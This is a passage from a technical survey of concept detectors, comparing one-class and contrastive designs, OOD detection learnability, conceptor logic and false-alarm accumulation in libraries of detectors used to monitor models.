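Whether a detector accepts an unbounded region depends on its shape, not on whether it had negatives. Scheirer and colleagues note that a one-class support vector machine without a kernel also accepts a half-space. Conversely, a contrastive detector can have a closed boundary. With a Gaussian kernel, a two-class support vector machine computes

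*f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b*

where *yᵢ* is +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, and *αᵢ* is the weight of each example. As in a concept activation region, the kernel values vanish far from every example, which leaves only *b*. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, prove that the accepted region is therefore bounded if and only if *b* is negative. Ordinary training can produce either sign, so they change the training objective to make *b* negative. Hein and colleagues prove something similar for networks built from Gaussian kernels, whose confidence far from the data spreads evenly over the classes.

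Volume is also a poor predictor of how many errors a detector will make. Scheirer and colleagues reduce open space risk by adding a second flat boundary parallel to the original, so the detector accepts only the slab between them. The share of a ball that a slab of fixed thickness fills shrinks toward zero as the ball grows, so the slab's risk in the two-ball model is zero. However, *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out that the slab still extends to infinity. In the toy example, a slab from 2 to 6 on the first axis accepts 95% of known dogs and 95% of horses.

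The measure can also be misleadingly high. In 4,096 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 5 × 10¹⁷. If a one-class detector accepted a ball 1% wider than the one containing the training data, almost all of the volume it accepted would be open space, and its risk would be practically 1. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as only one possible definition and acknowledge that it doesn't account for how inputs are distributed.

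Real activations do not fill the available space, so much of a half-space may never matter. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image therefore can't be arbitrarily far from the origin. The activations that a fixed network computes from images are bounded too, since a continuous function maps a bounded set of images to a bounded set of activations. However, Hein and colleagues did find inputs within the permitted pixel range that produced high confidence, so the problem remains in practice.

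The argument is weakest when the negatives are varied. Suppose the mean of every class lies 4 units from a common centre, each in a direction at right angles to all the others. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for up to 4,096 such classes. An analyst contrasts dogs with an equal mixture of *K* other classes, using the exact difference of means and a boundary halfway between the two means. The table shows the results for a class absent from training.

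| Number of negative classes *K* | Known dogs accepted | Unseen class accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 21% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 97.8% | 2.4% |

The accepted region is an unbounded half-space in every row. With one negative class, much of the direction reflects the peculiarities of that class. These average out over a hundred negative classes, so the direction runs from the common centre towards the dogs. The detector then rejects inputs from a new class that lacks the dogs' features, even though that class was absent from training.

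This result assumes that the unseen class is no more similar to dogs than the negatives are. If the cosine between the wolf and dog directions is 0.5, the detector trained on a hundred classes accepts about half of the wolves.

Scheirer and colleagues consider a classifier trained with negatives from many classes a valid solution to open-set recognition. They cite object detectors that generalise surprisingly well after training on a single positive and millions of negatives. They worry about cases where analysts know too little about the possible negatives to collect a good sample. The case against contrastive detectors is therefore strong for a probe trained on one narrow contrast, but considerably weaker for one trained against a wide range of negatives.

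### The claim that one-class detectors are safe

A one-class detector is not necessarily safe for inputs from classes absent from training. The region it accepts can be unbounded, unseen classes can fall inside that region, and rejecting anything unfamiliar is not always the cautious response.

Some one-class detectors, such as those based on cosine similarity or on reconstruction error from principal component analysis, accept unbounded regions. Even a bounded region may contain most of an unseen class. In the dog and horse example in 4,096 dimensions, the ball that accepts 95% of dogs also accepts about 93% of horses, compared with 4% in two dimensions. In the example with many classes at right angles, the ball accepts about 90% of an unseen class, compared with 2.4% for the half-space trained against a hundred classes. These figures assume the detector uses the exact mean and covariance,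 so more dog examples wouldn't help.

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is not always cautious. A detector fitted to harmful requests misses new kinds of harm by rejecting them, and a monitor fitted to normal traffic raises false alarms on new but harmless inputs.

### Density models that prefer unseen classes

A density model learns how probable each input is, but it can assign high values to classes absent from training, contrary to what researchers long expected. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported such cases in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, an invertible neural network that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

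| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images from an unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

Each colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of about 1.07 bits per dimension gives a typical house-number image roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other families of density model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models didn't remove it. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

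Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, with roughly the same mean but less variance. They derived this from an approximation for a restricted version of Glow, which correctly predicted that reducing the contrast of images would raise their likelihood. The same thing happens with an ordinary Gaussian if a class has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions and an unseen class has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. Members of the first class lie about 64 units from the mean and those of the unseen class only about 32, so a detector based on distance from the mean ranks the unseen class as more typical.

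A general identity describes the effect without assuming a Gaussian. If inputs come from a distribution *q*, their average log-density under a model *p* is

*E[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q, p)*

where the entropy *H(q)* measures how varied the inputs are and the divergence *KL(q, p)*, which is never negative, measures how badly *p* describes them. An unseen class incurs a penalty for the mismatch but can more than make up for it by being less varied. In the Gaussian example, it gains 0.69 per dimension from its lower entropy and loses only 0.32 from the mismatch. This fits the observation in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) that the failure is most likely when the unseen data are "simpler" than the training data.

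A later paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), attributes the failure to a difference between where the density is highest and where the data are. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all the data lie in a thin shell far from it. The proposed test therefore checks whether an input's likelihood is close to the likelihoods of known data, and counts unusually high values, as well as low ones, as evidence of novelty. This detected the unseen datasets in several of the difficult cases. In the Gaussian example, the test would easily catch the class at 32 units but not the horses, whose typical distance in 4,096 dimensions is 64.1 units, compared with 64.0 for dogs and a standard deviation of 0.7.

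*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) suggests a more modest safeguard of comparing a deep model's results with those of a full-covariance Gaussian or a model with fewer dimensions. This can expose errors specific to the deep model, but a Gaussian also assigns higher likelihood to a class whose inputs fall well inside the distribution it was fitted to.

All these experiments used raw pixels, and Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that their models captured low-level statistics more than image content. Activations from a deep layer should suffer less from this problem. But the Gaussian calculation also applies to activations, so an unfamiliar input that barely activates the network could produce an activation near the mean and be scored as a strong member of the class. Subtracting the density of a background set, as relative Mahalanobis distance does, reduces this error if such inputs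 are common in the background set.

### What one class of examples can teach

Whether better one-class methods could eventually solve these failures depends on what one assumes, as Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on in-distribution examples, approaches the lowest error that its family of detectors can achieve, at a guaranteed rate for every allowed pair of in-distribution and OOD data.

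Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not learnable with any useful family of detectors if the in-distribution and OOD inputs can come from any pair of distributions. The main obstacle is overlap between the two distributions. The best boundary through an overlap depends on where the OOD inputs lie and how common they are, and the training examples contain no information about either.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, learning can be impossible when the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For linear detectors in 4,096 dimensions, it is 4,097. A finite VC dimension guarantees that learning is possible with labelled examples of both classes, so the impossibility is due to the missing class, not to an overly complicated detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the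 Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend these results to AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so choosing a better threshold would not make learning possible.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result by showing that learning fails without overlap even if the family contains every conceivable detector and the required number of examples may vary from one distribution to another. If half the inputs are OOD, no method can guarantee an expected error below 25% in every case. In their counterexample, each ideal detector accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one, and no finite sample of acceptable numbers is enough to identify the exception.

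Stronger assumptions make learning possible. The most relevant one for concept detectors is a gap of known width τ between the class and everything else. Garov and Chaudhuri's method accepts every point within τ of a training example, much like a nearest-neighbour detector. It never accepts an OOD input, because none is that close, and it misses fewer members of the class with more examples. If the class also has a known maximum diameter, the number of examples needed has a fixed limit.

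That limit can be enormous. If the class fills a *d*-dimensional ball whose radius is twice the gap, covering it takes at least 2^*d* balls whose radius equals the gap. That is 1,024 balls in 10 dimensions and about 10¹²³³ in 4,096. The guarantee is useful only if the class's activations vary in just a few directions.

Assuming that the class is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members, helps less than one might expect. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a disc-shaped class with nearly all its examples on the rim. The region enclosed by any finite sample excludes almost all new examples, since they also lie on the rim. High-dimensional Gaussians come close to this worst case because most of their samples lie in a thin shell.

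Fang and colleagues also prove that learning is possible without overlap if the number of possible inputs is finite and the family includes almost every conceivable detector. This offers no practical reassurance because, although computers store activations with finite precision, 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ combinations of values. In a more practical case, where there are finitely many possible training distributions in a bounded space, learning is possible exactly when, for each training distribution, a single detector can be nearly optimal against all the OOD data that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is feasible when unseen images differ clearly in both content and style, but that no algorithm will work everywhere.

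Even a perfect OOD detector would reject a kind of dog that is absent from the training distribution. These theorems assume that the training examples come from the same distribution as everything the detector should accept, so the new kind of dog counts as OOD, just as a horse does.

### Requiring both tests to pass

A detector can combine a contrastive boundary with a closeness test and accept only inputs that pass both. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* introduced one example, the W-SVM. According to Mendes Júnior and colleagues, it first applies a one-class support vector machine, which keeps the accepted region bounded. Inputs that pass go to a contrastive support vector machine, which estimates the probability that the input belongs to the class and the probability that it does not belong to the known negatives, then multiplies the two. The design follows the principle that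 the probability of membership should fall as an input moves away from known data. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes the corresponding definition of open space as everything farther than a fixed distance from all training examples.

Requiring an input to pass both tests can't raise the false positive rate or recall above that of either test alone. In the toy example, a detector that requires a first coordinate above 2 and a distance below 2.45 accepts 94% of known dogs, 2% of cars, 4% of horses and 4% of new dogs. It rejects most of the horses that the contrastive detector accepts, and it accepts about half as many cars as the one-class detector, but it still rejects most new dogs.

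The combination would be much less effective in 4,096 dimensions, because the closeness test accepts nearly every input. It can work better in a space shaped by contrastive training. *GIM* (Amit, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) trains a network so that each known class forms a compact cluster far from the others, then fits a Gaussian to each cluster. An input that is improbable under all of the Gaussians counts as OOD, and any other input is assigned to the most probable class. *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2020) likewise uses an ordinary classifier only on inputs that pass a density test.

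Amit and colleagues suggest outputs of 24 to 64 numbers. With 32 dimensions and the original gap of 4 units, a ball that keeps 95% of dogs accepts about 46% of horses, compared with 93% in 4,096 dimensions. Training is also meant to widen the gap. However, the features the network keeps depend partly on the other known classes, so a feature that distinguishes only an unseen class may be lost before the closeness test.

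The equivalent rule for a monitor is to raise an alarm unless an input resembles normal behaviour and does not resemble known attacks. An input on the wrong side of the contrastive boundary resembles something already labelled as negative, but one that fails only the closeness test is unfamiliar, so a system can send it to a person to label. Those labels supply the information about horses and new dogs that the training data lacked.

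## Adding and combining concept detectors

People who label unfamiliar inputs may find a concept that deserves its own detector. An analyst then has to add it to a library, meaning a set of detectors that run side by side on the same network. The usual argument for one-class detectors at this point is that they are modular, but "modular" can mean four things, and a design can have some of them without the others:

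1. Independent fitting: an analyst can fit a detector without data from the other concepts.
2. Stability: adding a concept leaves the scores of existing detectors unchanged.
3. Comparability: a score means the same thing whichever detector produces it.
4. Composition: logical rules such as "A and not B" work on the detectors' outputs.

### Four designs compared

A one-class detector uses only positive examples of its own concept. A one-versus-rest probe also uses examples of every other concept in the library as negatives. A matched-pair probe uses negatives written specifically for it, and a shared-background detector contrasts its positives with one broad sample used for the whole library.

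| Design | Independent fitting | Stability | Comparability | What "not A" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class | Yes | Yes | Only with a correction for volume | Unlike the known examples of A |
| One-versus-rest | No | Only without refitting | Only if all probes share the same training data | More like the other concepts |
| Matched-pair | Yes, with its own negatives | Yes | No | More like A's matched negatives |
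| Shared-background | Yes, with the background | Yes, while the background stays fixed | Yes, if the fitted distributions are accurate | More like ordinary inputs |

Any detectors that give yes-or-no answers can be combined to some extent, but "not" means different things for one-class and contrastive detectors. Suppose a rule raises an alarm for threats that are not fiction. With a one-class fiction detector, a threat in an unfamiliar genre of story counts as "not fiction" and sets off the alarm. With a contrastive probe trained to separate novels from news reports, the result depends on which side of the probe's boundary the story falls.

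Comparability is where one-class detectors are weaker than their reputation. Take two concepts in 100 dimensions whose centres are 10 units apart. Concept A has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and concept B a standard deviation of 2. A typical member of A has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100 from A's mean, but only (100 + 100)/4 = 50 from B's mean. B appears to be the better match only because it is broad. The full Gaussian score corrects for this by adding the logarithm of the covariance's determinant, which measures volume:

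*d(x)² + log det Σ*

The extra term is 0 for A and 100 × log 4 ≈ 139 for B, so the totals are 100 and 189, and A is correctly chosen because its total is lower. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) uses this full score in its theory but only the distance in its implementation, which it describes as a common variant.

When detectors share a background, each score is ideally the log likelihood ratio of a concept to that background. Subtracting one score from another cancels the background and leaves the log likelihood ratio between the two concepts. Matched-pair scores have no common reference because each probe's zero point depends on its own negative examples.

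### The work of adding the 101st concept

Suppose a library has 100 concepts with 300 positive examples each. The table counts what the next concept requires.

| Design | New examples | Old data needed | Detectors to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class | 300 positives | None | 1 |
| One-versus-rest, with refitting | 300 positives | 30,000 examples | 101 |
| One-versus-rest, without refitting | 300 positives | 30,000 examples | 1 |
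| Matched-pair | 300 positives, 300 negatives | None | 1 |
| Shared-background | 300 positives | One stored mean and covariance | 1 |

Building the library of 100 concepts one at a time would take about 5,000 fits if every detector is refit after each addition, and 100 if only the new one is fit. Fitting a linear probe is quick, so the greater burden of refitting is probably storing all the old examples and checking 101 thresholds after every addition.

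When detectors are trained on matched pairs, most of the work is preparing the data. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. A language model rewrote sentences from old books into pairs, one with the concept and one without. A second prompted model relabelled every example, after the researchers had refined its instructions until it reached more than 90% agreement with a set of at least 360 manual labels. They kept only pairs with opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept. The same 30,000 source templates are used for every concept, and the finished text can be used to train probes on any language model. However, the ambition data does not determine how the ambition probe should respond to envy.

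An analyst can also leave the old one-versus-rest probes unchanged. This produces few false positives if the new concept is unlike the old ones. In the earlier example with classes at right angles, a dog probe trained against a hundred classes accepted only 2.4% of an unrelated new class, but about half of the wolves.

Refitting a dog probe with wolves among the negatives doesn't automatically stop it from accepting wolves. If wolves are one of a hundred equally weighted negative classes, they contribute only 1% of the negative mean, so a difference-of-means probe still accepts 49% of them, down from 51%. Giving wolves half of the total weight reduces this to about 4%, but the probe then accepts 96% of dogs instead of 98%, and about 4% of the other classes instead of 2.4%. Logistic regression should adjust more without reweighting, since examples near the boundary influence it most. A compromise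 that saves compute is to run the old probes on the new examples and refit only the ones that fire too often.

### When concepts overlap

That compromise assumes that no input belongs to both concepts. If the new concept is "husky", the dog probe should fire on husky examples, but a one-versus-rest refit would train it not to. Suppose 30 of the 300 original dogs are huskies, and the analyst adds 300 more huskies as negatives. Of the 330 husky examples, 30 are now labeled "dog" and 300 are labeled "not dog", so a well-fitted probe would give a husky only a 9% probability of being a dog.

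The remedy is to label every example for every concept, or to leave unknown labels out of training. Full labelling would mean checking the 30,000 old examples for huskies and the 300 new ones for each of the 100 old concepts. One-class and matched-pair detectors avoid this work because the husky examples never enter the dog detector's training. Shared-background detectors mostly avoid it too, since a few huskies in the background have little effect on the dog direction.

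Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, combined modular data collection with contrastive training to monitor language models. They collected positive examples separately for 23 concepts, such as "making a threat" and "taxation", then trained one classifier with 23 outputs on all of them. The training is contrastive because each example is labelled as positive for its own concept and zero for the other 22. Adding a concept therefore means retraining the classifier.

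The zeros are sometimes wrong, because a threatening sentence can also mention taxes. Even so, in 54% of the dialogues that Rozenfeld and colleagues analysed, the classifier scored more than one concept above its threshold on the same token. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from that figure how many of the joint detections were correct.

### Classes that arrive in sequence

Class-incremental learning is a closely related problem. Classes arrive in batches, called tasks, and after each batch the system must classify inputs among all the classes seen so far. In the strictest version, it can't keep any training examples from earlier batches.

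Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the problem into two factors:

*P(class) = P(class, given its task) × P(task)*

If a system gives the correct task a probability of 0.8 and the correct class within it a probability of 0.9, the correct class gets an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Kim, Xiao and colleagues proved that a low error in predicting the task guarantees a bounded error in detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs for each task, and vice versa. Good prediction within tasks and good OOD detection are therefore necessary and sufficient for learning classes in sequence.

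A concept library is the extreme case with one class per task. The first factor is then always 1, so the result depends only on how well each detector rejects the other concepts. The guarantee becomes weaker as the library grows. Suppose a library has 100 detectors, and the correct one gives an input a probability of 0.99 while each of the others gives it 0.01. Each detector puts 99% probability on the right answer, but after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the correct concept has only 0.99/(0.99 + 99 × 0.01) = 0.5, though it still ranks far above every other concept.

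In this theorem, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means belonging to another task in the same library. A probe trained against all the other concepts may therefore satisfy the requirement very well, so the theorem doesn't by itself favor one-class detectors. It also assumes that classes don't overlap, and it applies to a finished system regardless of the training method. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) goes on to study whether such a system can be learned, but its proof assumes that OOD detection is learnable, which Fang and colleagues showed is not true in general.

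The order in which classes arrive provides a better argument for one-class detectors. Khademi Nori and Kim (2024) proved in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* that discriminative models, which learn only the differences between classes, can't be optimal when classes arrive in successive tasks. The reason is task confusion, which means the system has to tell apart classes from different tasks without knowing which task an input comes from. Models of each class's own distribution can be optimal. But Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that an ordinary out-of-distribution detector for each task is not the best way to choose between tasks. They use a likelihood ratio that draws on information from the other tasks, including saved examples. So the best way to choose between known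 classes is again contrastive, if the system can store information about the alternatives.

### Results on frozen features

The simplest incremental classifier stores the mean activation of each class and assigns an input to the nearest one. *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (2025) uses this method as a baseline for classifying skin lesions, with no training beyond computing the means. *TAP* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares it with more elaborate methods on nine image datasets. All the methods in the table use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The table shows their accuracy after the last batch on two of the datasets: ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, and a set of car photographs.

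| Method | ImageNet-R, ten equal batches | ImageNet-R, half the classes first | Cars, ten equal batches | Cars, half the classes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mean (SimpleCIL) | 74.55% | 74.55% | 87.35% | 87.35% |
| Covariance per class (FeCAM) | 76.43% | 76.43% | 87.32% | 87.32% |
| Streaming discriminant analysis (SRDA) | 64.47% | 67.02% | 80.01% | 87.79% |
| TAP | 83.05% | 83.27% | 91.31% | 91.33% |

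The first two methods end with the same accuracy under both schedules. The same was true on the other seven datasets, except for a difference of 0.03 points on one. This is direct evidence that each class's description depends only on its own images and stays stable as other classes are added. Covariances helped on six of the nine datasets. Final accuracy under the first schedule averaged 75.9% with covariances and 72.4% with nearest means.

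TAP did better than both by giving up some stability. It stores a mean and a covariance for each class, then blends each covariance with the average over all classes. On ImageNet-R, per-class covariances alone gave a final accuracy of 71.15%, lower than nearest-mean classification. Blending raised it to 81.27%, and adding text descriptions of the classes raised it to 83.05%. Accuracy averaged over all stages was 86.6% with blending, compared with 85.2% for the shared covariance alone and 78.7% for per-class covariances alone.

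Each new class changes the shared covariance, which changes the scores of every old class. Wang and colleagues' method updates these scores from stored statistics, without the old images, and training on all ten batches took 161 seconds on one graphics card. The stored statistics can be large, however. CLIP's activations have only 512 entries, but for activations with 4,096 entries, 101 covariances would take about 3.4 gigabytes at standard precision, compared with less than 2 megabytes for a library of linear probes.

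These accuracies measure how often the system picks the right class among known classes, but not how often it raises false alarms on inputs that belong to none of them. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, tested the detection of unknown inputs with a classifier that learned ImageNet-R in five batches. It mistook members of older classes for unknown inputs much more often than it did members of recent ones. The underlying network was frozen, but the batches shared one classifier, and training on later batches biased it toward newer classes. A single threshold for "unknown" therefore became less suitable for older classes as the classifier learned more. Separately fitted detectors on a frozen network can't drift in this way, though the mix of inputs they receive can still change.

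### Jaeger's speakers

Jaeger proposed conceptors, which describe the directions that a class's activations occupy, as a way to add classes to a classifier without revisiting old data. He argues that a discriminative classifier must be retrained on the whole dataset when a class is added, because it learns contrasts between classes. Since a conceptor describes only one class, it can be computed from that class's positive examples alone.

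Jaeger tested the idea on recordings of nine men pronouncing two Japanese vowels, with 30 training recordings per speaker and 370 test recordings in total. He ran each recording through a random network of ten neurons and combined the network's activations with the input into a vector *z* of 88 numbers. He fitted one conceptor *C⁺* per speaker and assigned each test recording to the speaker with the highest *zᵀC⁺z*. This score uses only positive evidence and gave 8.5 test errors on average.

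He then gave each speaker *j* a second conceptor for negative evidence:

*C⁻ⱼ = NOT (C⁺ of any other speaker)*

"Any" stands for a logical OR over the other eight conceptors.

| Method | Average errors out of 370 |
|---|---|
| Positive evidence | 8.5 |
| Negative evidence | 5.9 |
| Both combined | 4.9 |
| Regularised linear classifier | 5.1 |

Positive evidence alone did worse than the linear classifier, and adding the negative conceptors closed the gap. But negative conceptors are contrastive. Each is defined against all the other speakers, so adding a tenth speaker changes all nine existing ones. Under the rules of conceptor logic, each update takes a single operation, which combines the old *C⁻ⱼ* with NOT *C⁺₁₀* using AND. Jaeger also set one common aperture by averaging the best value over all speakers, so each conceptor also depends slightly on the rest of the library.

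Jaeger acknowledges that the combined method is discriminative, but says it compares classes at test time instead of during training. His claim about data still holds, because the update needs no old recordings. In this sense the method has independent fitting, but it lacks stability. He also suggests an "other" class, defined as NOT any known speaker, but had not tried it.

A refined version added each test recording to a speaker's training data before computing the evidence for that speaker. This reduced the errors to 3.4 but increased the time per recording from 0.7 to 64 milliseconds.

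### AND and NOT on conceptors

The NOT of a conceptor *A* is *I − A*, as noted earlier. Its AND with another conceptor *B* is

*A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹*

If *A* and *B* have the same principal directions, NOT and AND act on each direction separately. If *A* multiplies the component along a direction by *a* and *B* multiplies it by *b*, then NOT *A* multiplies it by 1 − *a*, and *A* AND *B* multiplies it by *ab/(a + b − ab)*. The table shows examples of both operations.

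| Factor in *A* | Factor in *B* | *A* AND NOT *B* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The result keeps directions that are strong in *A* and nearly absent from *B*, and suppresses the rest. This operation only approximates logical "and not". In the last row, *A* and *B* are the same conceptor, so the result should be empty, but a third of the component remains.

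Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, used this combination to steer models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They recorded activations from 15 attempts at a task, fitted one conceptor to the successes and another to the failures, and computed

*C = C_success AND NOT C_failure*

During new attempts, they replaced each activation *h* with a blend of *h* and *Ch*. They also tried *C_success* alone, so the experiment directly compares one-class and contrastive versions of the same method, which is rare. The table shows average success rates for the model π0.5 on two sets of simulated kitchen tasks. "Contrastive" gives the results for a single conceptor and for a separate one at each step of computing a movement.

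| Tasks | No steering | Successes only | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 43% | 63% | 76% and 80% |
| RoboCasa | 40% | 56% | 55% and 55% |

Subtracting failures helped a great deal on LIBERO-10 but not at all on RoboCasa. The RoboCasa result for this model is an exception to Miao and colleagues' conclusion that contrastive steering consistently outperforms the positive-only version. They also found that a conceptor from one task could help with another. The gain tended to be larger when the two tasks had similar failure directions, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.49 on the two benchmarks, but similarity between success directions made no detectable difference. The part of a contrastive conceptor that is useful across tasks may therefore be the part derived from failures.

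These results are about steering, and the same formula could make a poor detector. Miao and colleagues subtract the mean from each set of activations before fitting its conceptor, so a difference between the means does not affect *C*. The known dogs and cars of the toy example have the same spread, so both would get the conceptor 0.5*I*, and "dog and not car" would be 0.33*I*, which scales every direction equally. A plain difference of means separates the two classes easily.

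Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, found a case where COAST barely works even for steering. A simulated agent could reach its goal by an upper or a lower route, and took the upper one 43% of the time. COAST raised this to 49%, while a method based on the gradients of the agent's chosen actions raised it to 82%. The agent's activation at the fork is the same whichever route it then takes, so the contrast can only capture differences that arise afterwards. A detector that only has to identify the route taken could still use those later activations.

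### Rules over many detectors

Rozenfeld and colleagues apply logic to the detectors' decisions instead of their matrices. Their phishing rule fires if the model is creating content and there is either a request to click or provide something or a mention of personal information. Their tax-scam rule requires both a threat and the topic of taxation. An analyst can write a new rule over existing concepts without training new detectors.

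For nine kinds of misuse, these rules had an average false positive rate close to zero on harmless but closely related conversations, compared with 7% for a classifier trained directly on examples of each kind. GPT-4.1 generated both the training sentences and the test conversations, so results on other conversations are a useful check. On two collections of ordinary conversations, the rules had false positive rates of 8.8% and 0.8%, which suggests that a threshold that works well on one kind of conversation may be much too loose on another.

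Combining detectors with AND reduces false alarms but also recall. If two independent detectors each have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, requiring both gives 81% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate. With NOT, a detector's misses become false alarms. If a rule exempts fiction and the fiction detector has 90% recall, the rule fails to exempt a tenth of the fiction.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a score, the geometric mean of the required concepts' probabilities, to make a rule's sensitivity adjustable. They expect the score to drop sharply if any concept is missing, but the drop is smaller when a rule requires more concepts. Two concepts at 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, while three at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.52, which would pass a threshold of one half. Taking the lowest probability as the score would be stricter.

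False positives also accumulate over the length of a conversation. In most of the experiments, a rule counts a concept as present if it was detected anywhere in the conversation, and the classifier processes text in segments of five tokens. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per segment and independent errors, a harmless conversation of 1,000 tokens would trigger a given concept 18% of the time.

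### False alarms across a library

False positives also accumulate across concepts. Suppose 100 detectors have independent errors and a false positive rate of 1% each. The chance that a clean input sets off none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366, so about 63% of clean inputs set off at least one. Errors in real detector libraries usually overlap, which lowers this figure, but the average number of false positives per clean input is still 1. If the errors overlap heavily, a few inputs set off many detectors each.

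A monitor made of one-class detectors for ordinary behaviour has the opposite problem, because each added detector reduces false alarms on ordinary traffic but can let more attacks through. If the monitor raises no alarm when any detector accepts an input, and each of 100 detectors independently accepts 1% of attacks, it misses 63% of them.

Keeping the overall false positive rate of 100 independent concept detectors at 1% requires a rate of about 0.01% for each detector. In a simple model where scores are Gaussian and positives average 4 standard deviations above clean inputs, lowering a detector's false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% reduces its recall from 95% to 61%. Verifying the lower rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 clean inputs, even if none of them triggers a false alarm.

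A shared background set helps calibrate detectors of any design. The analyst runs every detector on the set and replaces each raw score with the share of background inputs that score higher. A threshold of 0.1% then flags the same share of the background for every concept, which can miss most examples of a common concept. If 1% of the background inputs are dogs, a dog detector that flags only 0.1% of the background can find at most a tenth of the dogs, so the analyst has to remove known dogs from the background first.

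Even when two detectors have the same recall and false positive rate, alarms for the rarer concept are less likely to be correct. With 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 90% of alarms are correct for a concept that occurs in 1% of inputs, but fewer than 1% are correct for a concept that occurs in one input in 100,000.

The analyst can also use the background to measure the combined false alarm rate without assuming that the detectors are independent. For each clean input, the analyst takes the most extreme calibrated score from any detector, then uses these scores to set one threshold for the whole library. Adding a concept can only make these scores more extreme, so the analyst has to tighten the threshold to keep the overall rate constant. Every existing detector then loses a little recall, even though its own scores haven't changed.

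## Image experiments on the value of a few negatives

The earlier sections used synthetic clouds of points to represent horses and new dogs. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers ran similar comparisons on photographs. They trained some detectors on a single class and others on a single class plus a few negatives, then tested all of them on classes absent from training.

### One class against the rest

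The standard test turns a classification dataset into a set of anomaly-detection problems. CIFAR-10, for example, contains small photographs in ten classes. Researchers choose one class as normal and train a detector on its 5,000 training images. They test it on 10,000 new images from all ten classes, counting the other nine classes as anomalies. They repeat this with each class as the normal one and average the AUROCs. ImageNet-30 is used for a harder version of this test, with 30 classes of larger photographs.

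The results apply equally to a monitor that treats dogs as normal and to a detector that fires on dogs, because reversing both the scores and the labels leaves AUROC unchanged. However, of the two kinds of surprise in the toy example, the test includes plenty of horses but no new kind of dog, since the normal test images come from the same collection as the training images. The test therefore does not penalize a detector for rejecting everything unfamiliar.

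### Learning features from normal images only

Deep SVDD, described earlier, trains a network to map normal images close to a fixed point *c*, but it can collapse by mapping every input there. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced the method and proved that several ordinary design choices allow this collapse:

- If training can move *c*, the network can set all its weights to zero, which gives every image the same output, and *c* can move to that output.
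- If a layer adds constants, called bias terms, the network can ignore the image and use the constants to reach *c*.
- If a unit's output has a nonzero limit, large weights can push it to that limit for every image, so it acts as a constant.

Deep SVDD therefore fixes *c* near the network's initial outputs, omits bias terms and uses units without such limits. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) replaces the restrictions on bias terms and units with changes to training, such as a penalty when the outputs vary too little within a batch. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse first among the original method's weaknesses.

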